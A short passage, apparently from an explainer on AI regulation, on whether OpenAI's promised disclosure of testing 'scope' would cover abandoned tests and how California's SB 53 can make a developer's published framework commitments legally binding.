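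OpenAI's phrase comes closest to covering a failed method, because a full account of the scope of testing would include the volunteer study and perhaps the simulation. But OpenAI reserved the right to summarise or redact, and "scope" could equally mean a list of topics or a list of tests.

SB 53 can make a large developer's disclosure promises legally binding, because the developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If a developer promised in its framework to list every test it started, including those it abandoned, leaving out a simulation that crashed could become a violation. The developer could later delete the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.
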